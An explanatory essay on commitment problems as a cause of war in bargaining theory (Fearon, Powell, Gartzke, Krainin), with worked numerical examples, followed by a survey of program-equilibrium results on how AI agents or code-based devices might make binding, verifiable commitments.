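# Commitment problems as a cause of war, and what AI commitment ability could fix

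## War as a failed bargain, and what a commitment problem is

The bargaining theory of war, developed by political scientists and economists, treats war as a failed negotiation. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so two sides have less to divide after a war than before it. If they could foresee roughly how the war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Wars still happen, and one of the theory's main explanations is that states often cannot bind themselves to keep such an agreement. AI researchers have taken up this explanation because AI might let states, companies and AI systems make promises that others have good reason to believe. The same ability could also make threats believable, so it is unclear whether it would reduce or increase conflict.

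### The puzzle

Most later work frames the problem as Fearon (1995) did in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. A leader who expects to gain from fighting would gain more by getting the same concessions without a fight, and the other side would also be better off. So a war can remain unexplained even if, as historians often conclude, the leaders who began it wanted it because they expected to gain more than they would lose.

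For example, two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.3 and B wins all of it with probability 0.7, and the fighting destroys 0.2 of the territory's value whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from war, and B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A does better than war under any peaceful division that gives it more than 0.24, and B does better under any that leaves it more than 0.56, which means A gets less than 0.44. So any division that gives A between 0.24 and 0.44 is better than war for both. These divisions form the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, equals the value the war would destroy.

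*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) also treats the cost of war as the destruction of a fraction d of the prize. If p is A's chance of winning, the bargaining range runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Fearon subtracts a separate cost from each side's prospects, so the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B). In the example, the two ranges are the same if A's cost is 0.06 and B's is 0.14. In both versions, a more destructive war widens the range of possible deals.

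An unfair division of territory can explain why land changes hands, but it does not explain a war if both sides know the facts and any deal will hold. Suppose A holds only 0.1 of the territory. A would rather fight than accept this, since war is worth 0.24 to it. But B can raise A's share to 0.24 and keep 0.76, whereas fighting would bring B only 0.56. Powell shows that B's gain from conceding always equals the value that war would have destroyed, however large the concession, so B prefers conceding to fighting.

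The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker who bears the losses war causes. He leaves out leaders who reason badly and leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks the second case is very important in practice. The theory therefore does not cover some real wars, and an estimate of what better promises could prevent has to allow for them.

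### Why the sides miss the bargain

Fearon argues that only two mechanisms can plausibly lead rational states to war despite a bargaining range. One is private information that a state has about its own strength or resolve. Suppose A has secretly built up its army and correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B still believes A's chance is 0.3. A will accept no less than 0.48 and B will concede no more than 0.44, so no offer satisfies both.

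A could tell B about its army, but B knows that a weak state would say the same thing, since a reputation for strength brings better terms. Telling the truth can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how far its own army had improved. By Fearon's account, it could not use this knowledge in negotiations because the Russians had no reason to believe announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia kept refusing to compromise.

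The other mechanism, the commitment problem, can cause war even when both sides know the bargaining range exactly. They fight because one of them would later gain by breaking the settlement and the other expects this. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and the prospect of future dealings does not help, because a man shot in the back cannot retaliate.

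Between states, this can lead to pre-emptive war, in which one side attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, or to preventive war, in which a declining side attacks to avoid facing a stronger rival later. A related problem arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was the fear that he would use them to press for more. Powell traces all these cases to large, rapid shifts in power, meaning changes in what each side could win by fighting.

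In this account, states can distrust each other without doubting each other's motives. A state with no secrets and no special greed would still have reason to use a stronger position once it had one. Assurances of goodwill therefore do little, but changing what the state will later be able to do, or the consequences it would face for doing it, could help.

Fearon considered a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, but set it aside because most disputes involve several issues, and states can pay each other money, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Alternating kings would have been unworkable, but Fearon attributes this more to convention and domestic politics than to the nature of thrones. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment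 problem too. If A and B cannot split their territory, they can hold a lottery that gives A a 0.3 chance of getting all of it and B a 0.7 chance. Both prefer this to war, because the lottery is worth 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B, while war is worth 0.24 and 0.56. The obstacle is that the loser may refuse to hand over the territory.

A settlement that both sides prefer to war may not always exist. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) allow that pride or ideology can rule out both a compromise and a coin toss. In that case, a greater ability to make binding promises would not help.

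Powell offers one empirical reason to give commitment problems considerable weight. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After several years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do, so private information looks like a poor explanation for the later years. This seems reasonable, but evidence against private information doesn't establish that commitment problems are the cause, since a long war might also continue because the leaders on one side profit from it.

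### Promises and threats

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it the power to overwhelm them. It defines a commitment as a pledge to do something in the future or to refrain from it, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe. In bargaining theory, adversaries have reason to believe a pledge if breaking it would be impossible or would leave the pledger worse off than keeping it. Commitment ability is the capacity to make such pledges.

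The value of being able to commit is easiest to see when that ability is missing. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a corporation's legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. A firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner in exchange for a promise not to inform on him. Both men want this deal, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

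In the same essay, a house buyer uses commitment to take advantage of the seller. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A threat to do mutual harm also needs commitment behind it. A union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour would not want to carry it out when the time came, so the employer will ignore the threat unless the union has made itself unable to back down. If both sides make incompatible commitments, binding themselves to positions that cannot both be met, the bargain fails even though there was a range of deals both would have accepted.

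Schelling observes that a promise is owed to the other party in the bargain, whereas a threat works only if its target has no power to release the threatener from it. A device that enforced pledges only at the other party's request would therefore help promises more than threats, though a threatener could get around it by making the pledge to an accomplice. According to the lecture notes *credible commitments*, the maker of a threat loses something if it fails to influence the opponent, while the maker of a promise loses something if it succeeds. Threats that always succeeded would not appear in a historian's count of wars.

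Some writing on AI uses "commitment problem" more loosely. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, applies the phrase to the inability to make credible threats or promises, so solving commitment problems includes making threats more effective. The narrower meaning, in which a settlement better than war exists but fails because a party would later gain by breaking it, is more useful for asking about war.

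### Who would be making the commitments

An AI-empowered actor may be a state, a company or an AI system, and the three start from different positions. States have no higher court to enforce their agreements. They might use AI to monitor treaties or run parts of their armed forces. A state with a long lead in powerful AI (AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks) might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and to keep doing so.

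Companies can already commit to many things because courts enforce their contracts. They will probably have more trouble with pledges that no court can enforce, such as those between developers in rival countries. Their costly conflicts include lawsuits, which economists have explained in much the same way as Fearon explains wars.

AI systems may bargain on behalf of people or in pursuit of goals of their own. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that even highly intelligent systems might not find the better settlement unaided, because skill at bargaining is distinct from general competence. Its list of possible causes of failure includes an inability to commit, incompatible commitments, different ideas of fairness, malevolent preferences and uncertainty about the other party. Better commitment ability directly addresses the first of these, but it could make incompatible commitments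 more common.

### Counting what commitment ability would prevent and add

The overall effect of better commitment ability depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of expected loss from conflict that comes from commitment problems, r the part of that share that better commitment ability would remove, and n the loss from new conflict it would create, as a fraction of the original total. Expected loss then falls by s × r − n, as a fraction of that total. As an illustration, if commitment problems caused half of the expected loss and better ability removed two fifths of that half, it would prevent 20% of the total. If it also created new conflict that added 10%, the net reduction would be 10%, and if it added 20%, there would be no net reduction. Expected loss is a better measure than the number of wars because one great-power war could outweigh many small ones.

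The share s is hard to define because causes combine. In July 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear of decline probably worked together with other causes, such as private information. If removing either of two causes would have prevented a war, that war counts toward both causes' shares, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. The most workable definition of s is the share of conflict that would not have happened if perfectly binding promises had been available. The fraction r then measures how close real devices come to that ideal.

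Even perfect promises would not prevent every war. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish two cases. If the sides agree about their relative strength and are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength. In the earlier example, A would get 0.3, which is better than war for both sides whatever their costs. If strength itself is private information, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, even when treaties are fully binding. A strong state must receive more to stay peaceful, so weak states would claim to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war. AI might help here through verification (checking that a party has the capabilities it claims or keeps to the limits it claims), but that benefit is separate from the ability to make promises.

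Because the quantity n counts only fighting, it also leaves out threats that extract a concession without a fight, although these plainly leave the victim worse off.

No single kind of evidence covers all three quantities.

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | The conditions under which s, r and n are large or small | They give no frequencies |
| The record of past wars | s, and r to the extent that past agreements really bound anyone | Causes overlap, and past pledges may have been weaker than AI would allow |
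| Controlled experiments with people and AI agents | r and n | Stakes are low and settings artificial |
| Scenario studies | s in a future rivalry over AI | They record judgements about events that have not happened |
| Policy and engineering proposals | r | Designers may never have tried the device against a determined opponent |

The experiments need particularly careful interpretation because many of them study parties that have no way to bind themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for instance, set language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises and compared what they signalled with what they then did. The comparison is informative about bluffing and escalation, but only indirect evidence of how the same models would act if they could make irrevocable commitments.

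Historical evidence is likely to be least useful for estimating n. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations had any simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the available methods were ambiguous or unsure. If he was right, there are few historical cases in which anyone could make an irrevocable threat at will, so estimates of the harm from such threats have to rely heavily on models and experiments.

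## Formal models: how a shift in power leads to war

Powell studied when the inability to make binding promises is enough, on its own, to cause a war. In his model, both sides know everything that matters about each other, so private information cannot explain any fighting. Whether they fight depends on how fast power shifts compared with how much a war would destroy. The same calculation shows how strong a promise has to be to keep the peace. That may be the more useful result for judging what AI could add, since no real commitment device is likely to bind anyone perfectly.

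### The condition for war

Two sides, A and B, share a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income from a territory. Each values a benefit next period at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same benefit now. A patient side has a δ close to 1. All present and future benefits are worth T = 1/(1 − δ). In Powell's model, neither side can bind itself to a future division. Either can go to war and lock in an expected share of all future benefits, but war destroys some of those benefits. The share each side could lock in changes over time.

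Let W(A) and W(B) be what A and B could each get by fighting now, and W′(A) what A could get by fighting next period. If A wins with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits from then on, then W(A) = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

Suppose A is weak now and growing stronger. To stop B from attacking, A must offer B at least W(B). In the current period A can hand over everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, A will never settle for less than W′(A), because it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly promise B for the future is what remains, T − W′(A), and B values that today at δ times its size. So B attacks if

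W(B) > 1 + δ[T − W′(A)].

B would not believe an offer of more than this, since A would be promising to accept less than it could take. Because T equals the current period's 1 plus δT, subtracting W(A) from both sides and rearranging gives

δW′(A) − W(A) > T − [W(A) + W(B)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

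If both sides are very patient and A's chance of winning rises once, by Δ, and then stays there, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), B attacks if the rise is more than 25 percentage points. When war destroys half or more, no possible rise is large enough to make B attack.

This last result depends on the assumption that the damage from war is permanent. In Fearon's version, war causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as the sides grow more patient. Almost any increase in A's strength can then lead patient states to war. The longer the damage lasts in practice, the more realistic the assumption of permanent damage is.

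### An illustration

In a hypothetical rivalry, A would win a war with probability 0.3 now and 0.7 from the next period on, and war destroys 0.2 of the flow of benefits.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period. If it waits, A will be able to secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting, so B can keep at most 0.44 per period. Even if A gives B the whole benefit in the current period, B does better by attacking if 0.56/(1 − δ) is greater than 1 + 0.44δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is above about 0.79.

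The practical meaning of a δ of 0.79 depends on how long a period lasts. If leaders discount the future by 5% a year, δ falls to 0.79 when a period lasts a little under five years. So if A took longer than that to grow, it could buy B off by giving B everything in the meantime, but if A grew faster, even that would not be enough.

The war leaves A with an expected 0.24 per period and B with 0.56, and the other 0.2 is lost. A permanent division of 0.44 to A and 0.56 to B would have left B equally well off and given A 0.2 more. B refuses to wait because, as Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. B does not fear an attack, since it would concede once A is strong and there would be no war. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait the same way, because the United States was worried about Iraq's future leverage over oil, not an Iraqi invasion of America.

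### How strong a promise has to be

Peace in the example requires A to accept 0.44 per period when it could later fight for 0.56. A would gain 0.12 per period by breaking the agreement, so even an imperfect commitment is enough if the penalty for breaking it is at least that large. The required penalty would rise to 0.36 if A became certain to win. In general, when both sides are patient, the penalty must be at least Δ(1 − d) − d, the amount by which the shift exceeds the surplus.

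A has good reason to want this penalty, because without it B attacks and A's expected payoff is 0.24 instead of 0.44. If the device works, A never incurs the penalty.

The figure of 0.12 applies if B makes the offers, as the declining side does in Powell's account of preventive war. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands. A strong A could then demand 0.76, because B would get only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 by fighting. A would gain 0.32 by breaking the agreement, without having to fight, so the penalty would have to be that large.

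| A's later chance of winning | What A could secure by fighting, per period | Penalty needed if B makes the offers | Penalty needed if A makes the demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | none | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

*Illustration for very patient sides, with A's present chance of winning at 0.3 and war destroying 0.2 of the benefits.*

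Fearon notes that B has a commitment problem too. He argues that if B could bind itself to fight later instead of giving in to A's increased demands, it would have no need to fight now. The example supports him when the shift is moderate. If A's chance of winning rises only to 0.5 and A makes the demands, B will end up with 0.40, so it prefers to attack at once. But if B can bind itself to reject anything below 0.56, its threat prevents a war, because A will accept 0.44 when fighting would bring it only 0.40. If A's chance rises to 0.7, only a restraint on A can prevent war, because fighting would bring A 0.56, more than the 0.44 it would get by accepting B's terms.

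A rising state can restrain itself by limiting its power instead of promising how it will behave. Fearon points out that such a state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the example above, A could cap its growth so that its chance of winning never passed 0.55. It could then secure 0.44 by fighting, the same as the agreement would have given it, and B would have no reason to attack. For this to work, the cap has to last and B has to be able to check it.

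### First strikes and strategic territory

Powell's condition also covers Fearon's other two kinds of commitment problem. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if B does. If B keeps negotiating instead of attacking, A gets the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward A by 2f. Patient sides are sure to fight if 2f(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), striking first rather than being struck first must raise the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, the same threshold as for preventive war.

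Fearon doubts that pre-emption causes many wars by itself. Europe's leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then, and the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other problems harder to solve. In the example, an advantage of 20 points would not cause a war, but it would narrow the range of divisions that neither side would fight to change from 0.2 to 0.04. A small misjudgement of the other side's strength could then start a war.

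In Fearon's analysis, an offensive advantage creates a commitment problem only if attacking improves a state's chances of winning. If attacking only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of stable divisions shrinks, but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care most about surviving.

Bargaining over sources of power, such as the islands Stalin wanted from Finland, need not lead to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states, A and B, never fight as long as each small piece of territory adds only a little to A's strength. A asks for slightly more each time, and every demand leaves B indifferent between yielding and fighting. War requires a sudden jump in A's strength, for example when a mountain pass or a river line changes hands.

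How large a jump must be to cause war again depends on who makes the offers. If the side gaining territory makes them, it takes the whole surplus and leaves the other side no better off than if it fought, so a jump of any size can lead patient sides to war. If the side giving up territory makes the offers, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. When war destroys a fifth, that is 25 percentage points. This suggests that breaking a transfer into small steps can sometimes replace a promise, although B may still give up a great deal.

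### Commitment problems of other kinds

Powell's argument that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems extends beyond the lottery for a single territory to any way of settling a dispute that wastes resources. It also applies to leaders who enjoy taking risks, because a lottery gives them the gamble without the destruction of war. Powell compares this to firms in a contract dispute that prefer arbitration to a trial because it is cheaper and offers roughly the same odds. Arbitration is of little use to them if the loser can ignore the result and go to court anyway.

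The argument holds only if the sides agree on the odds, but within that limit binding promises could prevent such wars.­

An indivisible prize needs a stronger promise than a divisible one. In the example, the loser of the draw holds nothing and could expect to gain 0.24 by fighting if it is A, or 0.56 if it is B. The penalty for rejecting the result would have to be at least as large as that gain, compared with 0.12 for the divisible territory.

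Some wars arise from broken promises within a state. Powell sketches a model in which a ruling faction is more likely to keep power after winning a war than after making a peaceful settlement. Suppose B's ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction rules keeps 80% of the state's share and gives its domestic rival 20%. B's chance of winning is 0.7, as before. The ruling faction then prefers peace only if a settlement gives B at least about 0.83 of the territory, but A will concede no more than 0.76. A and B therefore fight, although B as a whole would gain from settling.

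The commitment problem here is between the two factions. The ruling faction would accept a settlement if its rival could bind itself to share the gains from peace generously after taking office. Even a fully reliable treaty between A and B would not bind the rival to do this. Devices that bind states to each other could therefore fail to prevent such wars, even though a commitment problem causes them.

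A commitment problem can also lead to war when power is not shifting. Most bargaining models count the losses from fighting but ignore military spending, which Powell includes. A state that spends heavily every year to deter its rival might prefer one war that, if won, would let it stop spending. For very patient states, at least one side prefers war if the fraction that war destroys is smaller than the two sides' combined military spending plus the disadvantage of letting the other side arm for an attack first. For example, if war destroys 0.2 and the two sides together spend 0.22 per period on deterrence, at least one side prefers war even without any such disadvantage.

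Powell's example is a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought deterrence would work, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States had a duty to choose the best moment to start a war. A binding limit on arms would address this problem. If both sides in the illustration could halve their spending without losing security, fighting would no longer be better than remaining at peace.

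### When a state chooses to grow stronger

In the model so far, A grows without deciding to, as it might through faster economic development. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, compares Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States, but power shifted gradually and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran has not been rising economically relative to the United States, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would radically change its position.

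A state can deter its rival from choosing to shift the balance of power. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 only if A pays for a weapons programme, and B can see the programme before it takes effect. B would attack on seeing it, because attacking gives B 0.56 and waiting gives it 0.44. A knows that it would pay for the programme and then get a war worth 0.24, when it could have had at least 0.24 without paying. So A does not start the programme, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their own model, where the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts, and peace prevails, when investment is perfectly transparent.

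The result changes when A can hide the programme. If B never attacked, A would be tempted to build in secret and become stronger. B knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that A is building, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Preventive war over a shift in power that A chooses therefore requires both a commitment problem and uncertainty. If A could bind itself not to build, B would have no reason to attack. A would also have no reason to build if B could see it doing so.

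A war with both causes counts toward the share of each. Verification may be easier to provide than a binding promise, and if AI improved both verification and commitment, crediting the whole benefit to commitment would be a mistake.

Verification helps only if B can detect the programme early enough to act, B's threat to attack is believable, and there is a decision for the threat to deter. If a state's military advantage from AI came as a by-product of commercial growth, its rival could watch every step and still face the original commitment problem. Powell's condition would then apply unchanged, and only a limit on how the state later used its power would help.

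### Slow shifts and uncertain ones

Powell emphasizes large, rapid shifts in power, but Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that a shift may lead to war only after some delay. He presents this as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, an older body of work on how the long rise and decline of great powers leads to war.

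Extending the earlier example shows why persistence matters. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over ten years, by 4 percentage points a year. No single year's shift comes close to the 25 points needed for war. But after ten years A will again insist on at least 0.56 per year. Even if A gives B everything until then, B does better by attacking at the start if B discounts the future by less than about 2.4% a year. If B discounts it by 5% a year, A could still offer enough to prevent an attack. For similar reasons, if A's rise is certain but will not begin for several years, B can enjoy good terms in the meantime and attack just before its own decline begins.

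For AI, this means a slow transition would not remove the commitment problem if it still ended in a very unequal balance of power. But the slower pace would give the rising side more time to compensate its rival, which helps most when leaders are impatient.

These calculations all assume that B knows how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in its model, but it finds that earlier models predict too many wars. The example shows one reason. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning may rise to 0.7 or may stay at 0.3. If it stays at 0.3, B can keep as much as 0.76 per period. If B is patient and makes the offers, it will attack only if it thinks the probability of A's rise is above 62.5%. At even odds, waiting is worth 0.60 to B, more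 than the 0.56 it would get from war.

This does not contradict Debs and Monteiro, because the two models concern different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a rival is secretly arming adds a reason to attack, while uncertainty about how far the rival will grow adds a reason to wait. Better forecasting could therefore be dangerous in some cases, since it could raise a state's estimated chance of decline from 50% to near certainty without providing any way to hold the rising side to an agreement.

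### Why fighting would end the problem, and which wars the theory can predict

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, asks why a war caused by a commitment problem would ever stop, when it is unclear how fighting makes states able to bind themselves. Suppose B attacks and cripples A's economy. Now B will be the stronger state in the future, and A has no reason to trust it. If they eventually settle anyway, Gartzke argues, fully informed states could have foreseen the settlement and adopted something similar before the war. If they cannot settle, they must fight until one of them physically cannot continue. Such a war would be so destructive that most states would accept a poor bargain to avoid it. He concludes that commitment problems cause only rare and intense wars, and notes that bitter civil wars seem to fit this description.

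Powell's model, published seven years later, offers an answer by assuming that war locks in a share of the future benefits because the winner eliminates the loser. If a war can do this, or can destroy whatever was making A stronger, fighting changes what A is able to do, and B no longer needs A's promise. If a war would only set A back by a few years, B gains less from attacking than the 0.56 in the example, and Powell's condition exaggerates the danger. Gartzke's suggestion that the states could adopt the final settlement in advance is harder to accept. That settlement holds because the war has removed A's means of breaking it, and A would have to give up those means voluntarily to get the same result without a war.

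Gartzke also suggests that a rising state could pay the full value of an agreement at the start, in a form that its rival consumes or that is hard to take back, such as foreign aid or infrastructure. Powell's model rules this out because A can hand over no more than one period's benefit. With δ at 0.95, A would need to pay B a further 1.84 at the start, nearly twice that limit. A would gain by borrowing this amount if it could convince the lender that it would repay, which might be possible even when A cannot make a credible promise to B.

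Gartzke's main argument concerns private information. Suppose two states are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and A does not know how much fighting would cost B. A makes the best offer it can, given what it knows about B. War follows if B's costs turn out to be lower than A had reason to expect. A's offer already reflects anything that would have helped it predict this, so whatever decides between war and peace must be something A could not predict. An outside observer with no better information cannot predict it either. Gartzke concludes that researchers can identify which states might fight, but that predicting which crises will become wars is close to predicting a coin toss. In his view, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

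This objection is weaker against a pure commitment problem. In Powell's model, war is certain once the shift in power is larger than the surplus. But real leaders have to guess how fast a rival will grow and how much a war would destroy, and historians can rarely recover those guesses precisely. Fearon accepts that the absence of a world government cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not, since it is always absent. The size of the shift and the destruction from war do vary, so the theory can support the claim that wars will be more common when power shifts quickly and fighting destroys little. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a particular war would not have happened if the rising side had been able to bind itself.

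## Theory of AI agents: what they could bind themselves to

The models of war above assume that neither side can bind itself to a future division. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied the opposite case, in which each party hands its decision to a device, such as a computer program, that the other party can examine. They find that such devices could in principle prevent almost any war caused by a commitment problem. Most of the doubt is about whether real AI systems could serve as such devices.

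Software has some advantages over people and governments in making credible commitments. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that people have only partial access to each other's intentions, through signs such as tone of voice and facial expression, and make their commitments credible with devices that take more effort, such as contracts, treaties and audits. A program's owner can give a rival its full code, and the rival can run a copy as often as it likes. A program also doesn't face elections or hand over office to a successor who might reject a treaty, although its owner may be able to replace it.

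### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. It applies this to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Fearon's two gunslingers are in this position, with shooting as defection.

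In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that reads the other program and chooses an action. The program he proposes compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a "program equilibrium".

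Tennenholtz extends this to games with any number of players. Programs can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it would get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the territorial dispute described earlier, programs could hold the two sides to any division in the bargaining range.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, however, ends after one move. An agreement can prevent a preventive war only if A keeps it after growing stronger, so A's program has to stay in control for as long as the agreement lasts. Tennenholtz assumes that the submitted program makes the decision, and his result does not show what would stop A from replacing the program later.

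A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is also impractical for rivals who build their own systems, because it would defect against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof that both programs cooperate exists, each will find it and cooperate. The logical system they use can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and the programs find that proof. Such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

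Programs can also simulate each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) develops a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The chance of cooperating outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.05, the simulations go about 20 levels deep on average, and an opponent that always defects gets an expected payoff of 0.15, compared with 2 from cooperating. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024), this approach is more practical than searching for proofs, but simulation-based programs need a shared source of random numbers to sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

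### Conditional commitments in general

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study commitment devices of any kind that choose a player's action in response to the other player's device. In one of their examples, two divorcing spouses can each hire a lawyer who is either flexible or tough, and the lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. Although the couple's payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other choice. This works because the lawyers can recognise each other's types, and AI agents would need an equally reliable way to do so.

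Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device itself rather than to the action that device chooses, so that every pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome. They prove that every two-player game has a set of devices that can sustain every feasible combination of expected payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. The players can still make no commitment and play the original game.

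The theorem also covers prizes that cannot be divided. In one of their games, each player gets 2 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. No single pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but a fair draw to decide who gives way gives each an average of 5. They also describe a draw that settles a similar dispute over a single item without a mediator. Each player submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope, and a contract awards the item to one player if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. A player who picks at random makes the draw fair whatever the other does. Powell's difficulty with lotteries was that the loser might refuse to hand over the territory, which the loser cannot do if a device carries out the result.

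The theorem does not predict that the players will reach a good outcome. Kalai and colleagues note that there are very many equilibria and the players need to coordinate on one, perhaps by talking first. Some equilibria leave the players no better off than they would be without commitment devices. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma remains an equilibrium however much the programs can learn about each other.

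### Disclosing private information on conditions

These results assume that the players have no secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends them to private information, using an example of a possible war. A does not know whether B's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is B's weak point. A would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but lose more from an attack on the other place, so it will not guess. Inspectors who came to measure B's army would also discover the weak point, so a strong B keeps them out. If A thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that only a weak B would accept. A strong B rejects the offer, and they fight.

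In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a device that decides how to act and whether to reveal its private information. B's device reveals all of B's private information, but only to a party whose device will do the same in return and carry out the agreed settlement. It punishes any other party and reveals nothing to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any efficient settlement that each side expects to be at least as good as being punished.

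Baliga and Sjöström reach a different conclusion, that no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace when strength is private information, because in their model a weak state can claim to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a side can withhold information but cannot falsify it, so their theorem depends on verification as well as commitment. Commitment also supports verification, because B can safely admit inspectors only if A has bound itself not to exploit what they find. The same arrangement could help when one state suspects another of arming in secret, which Debs and Monteiro identify as a cause of preventive war.

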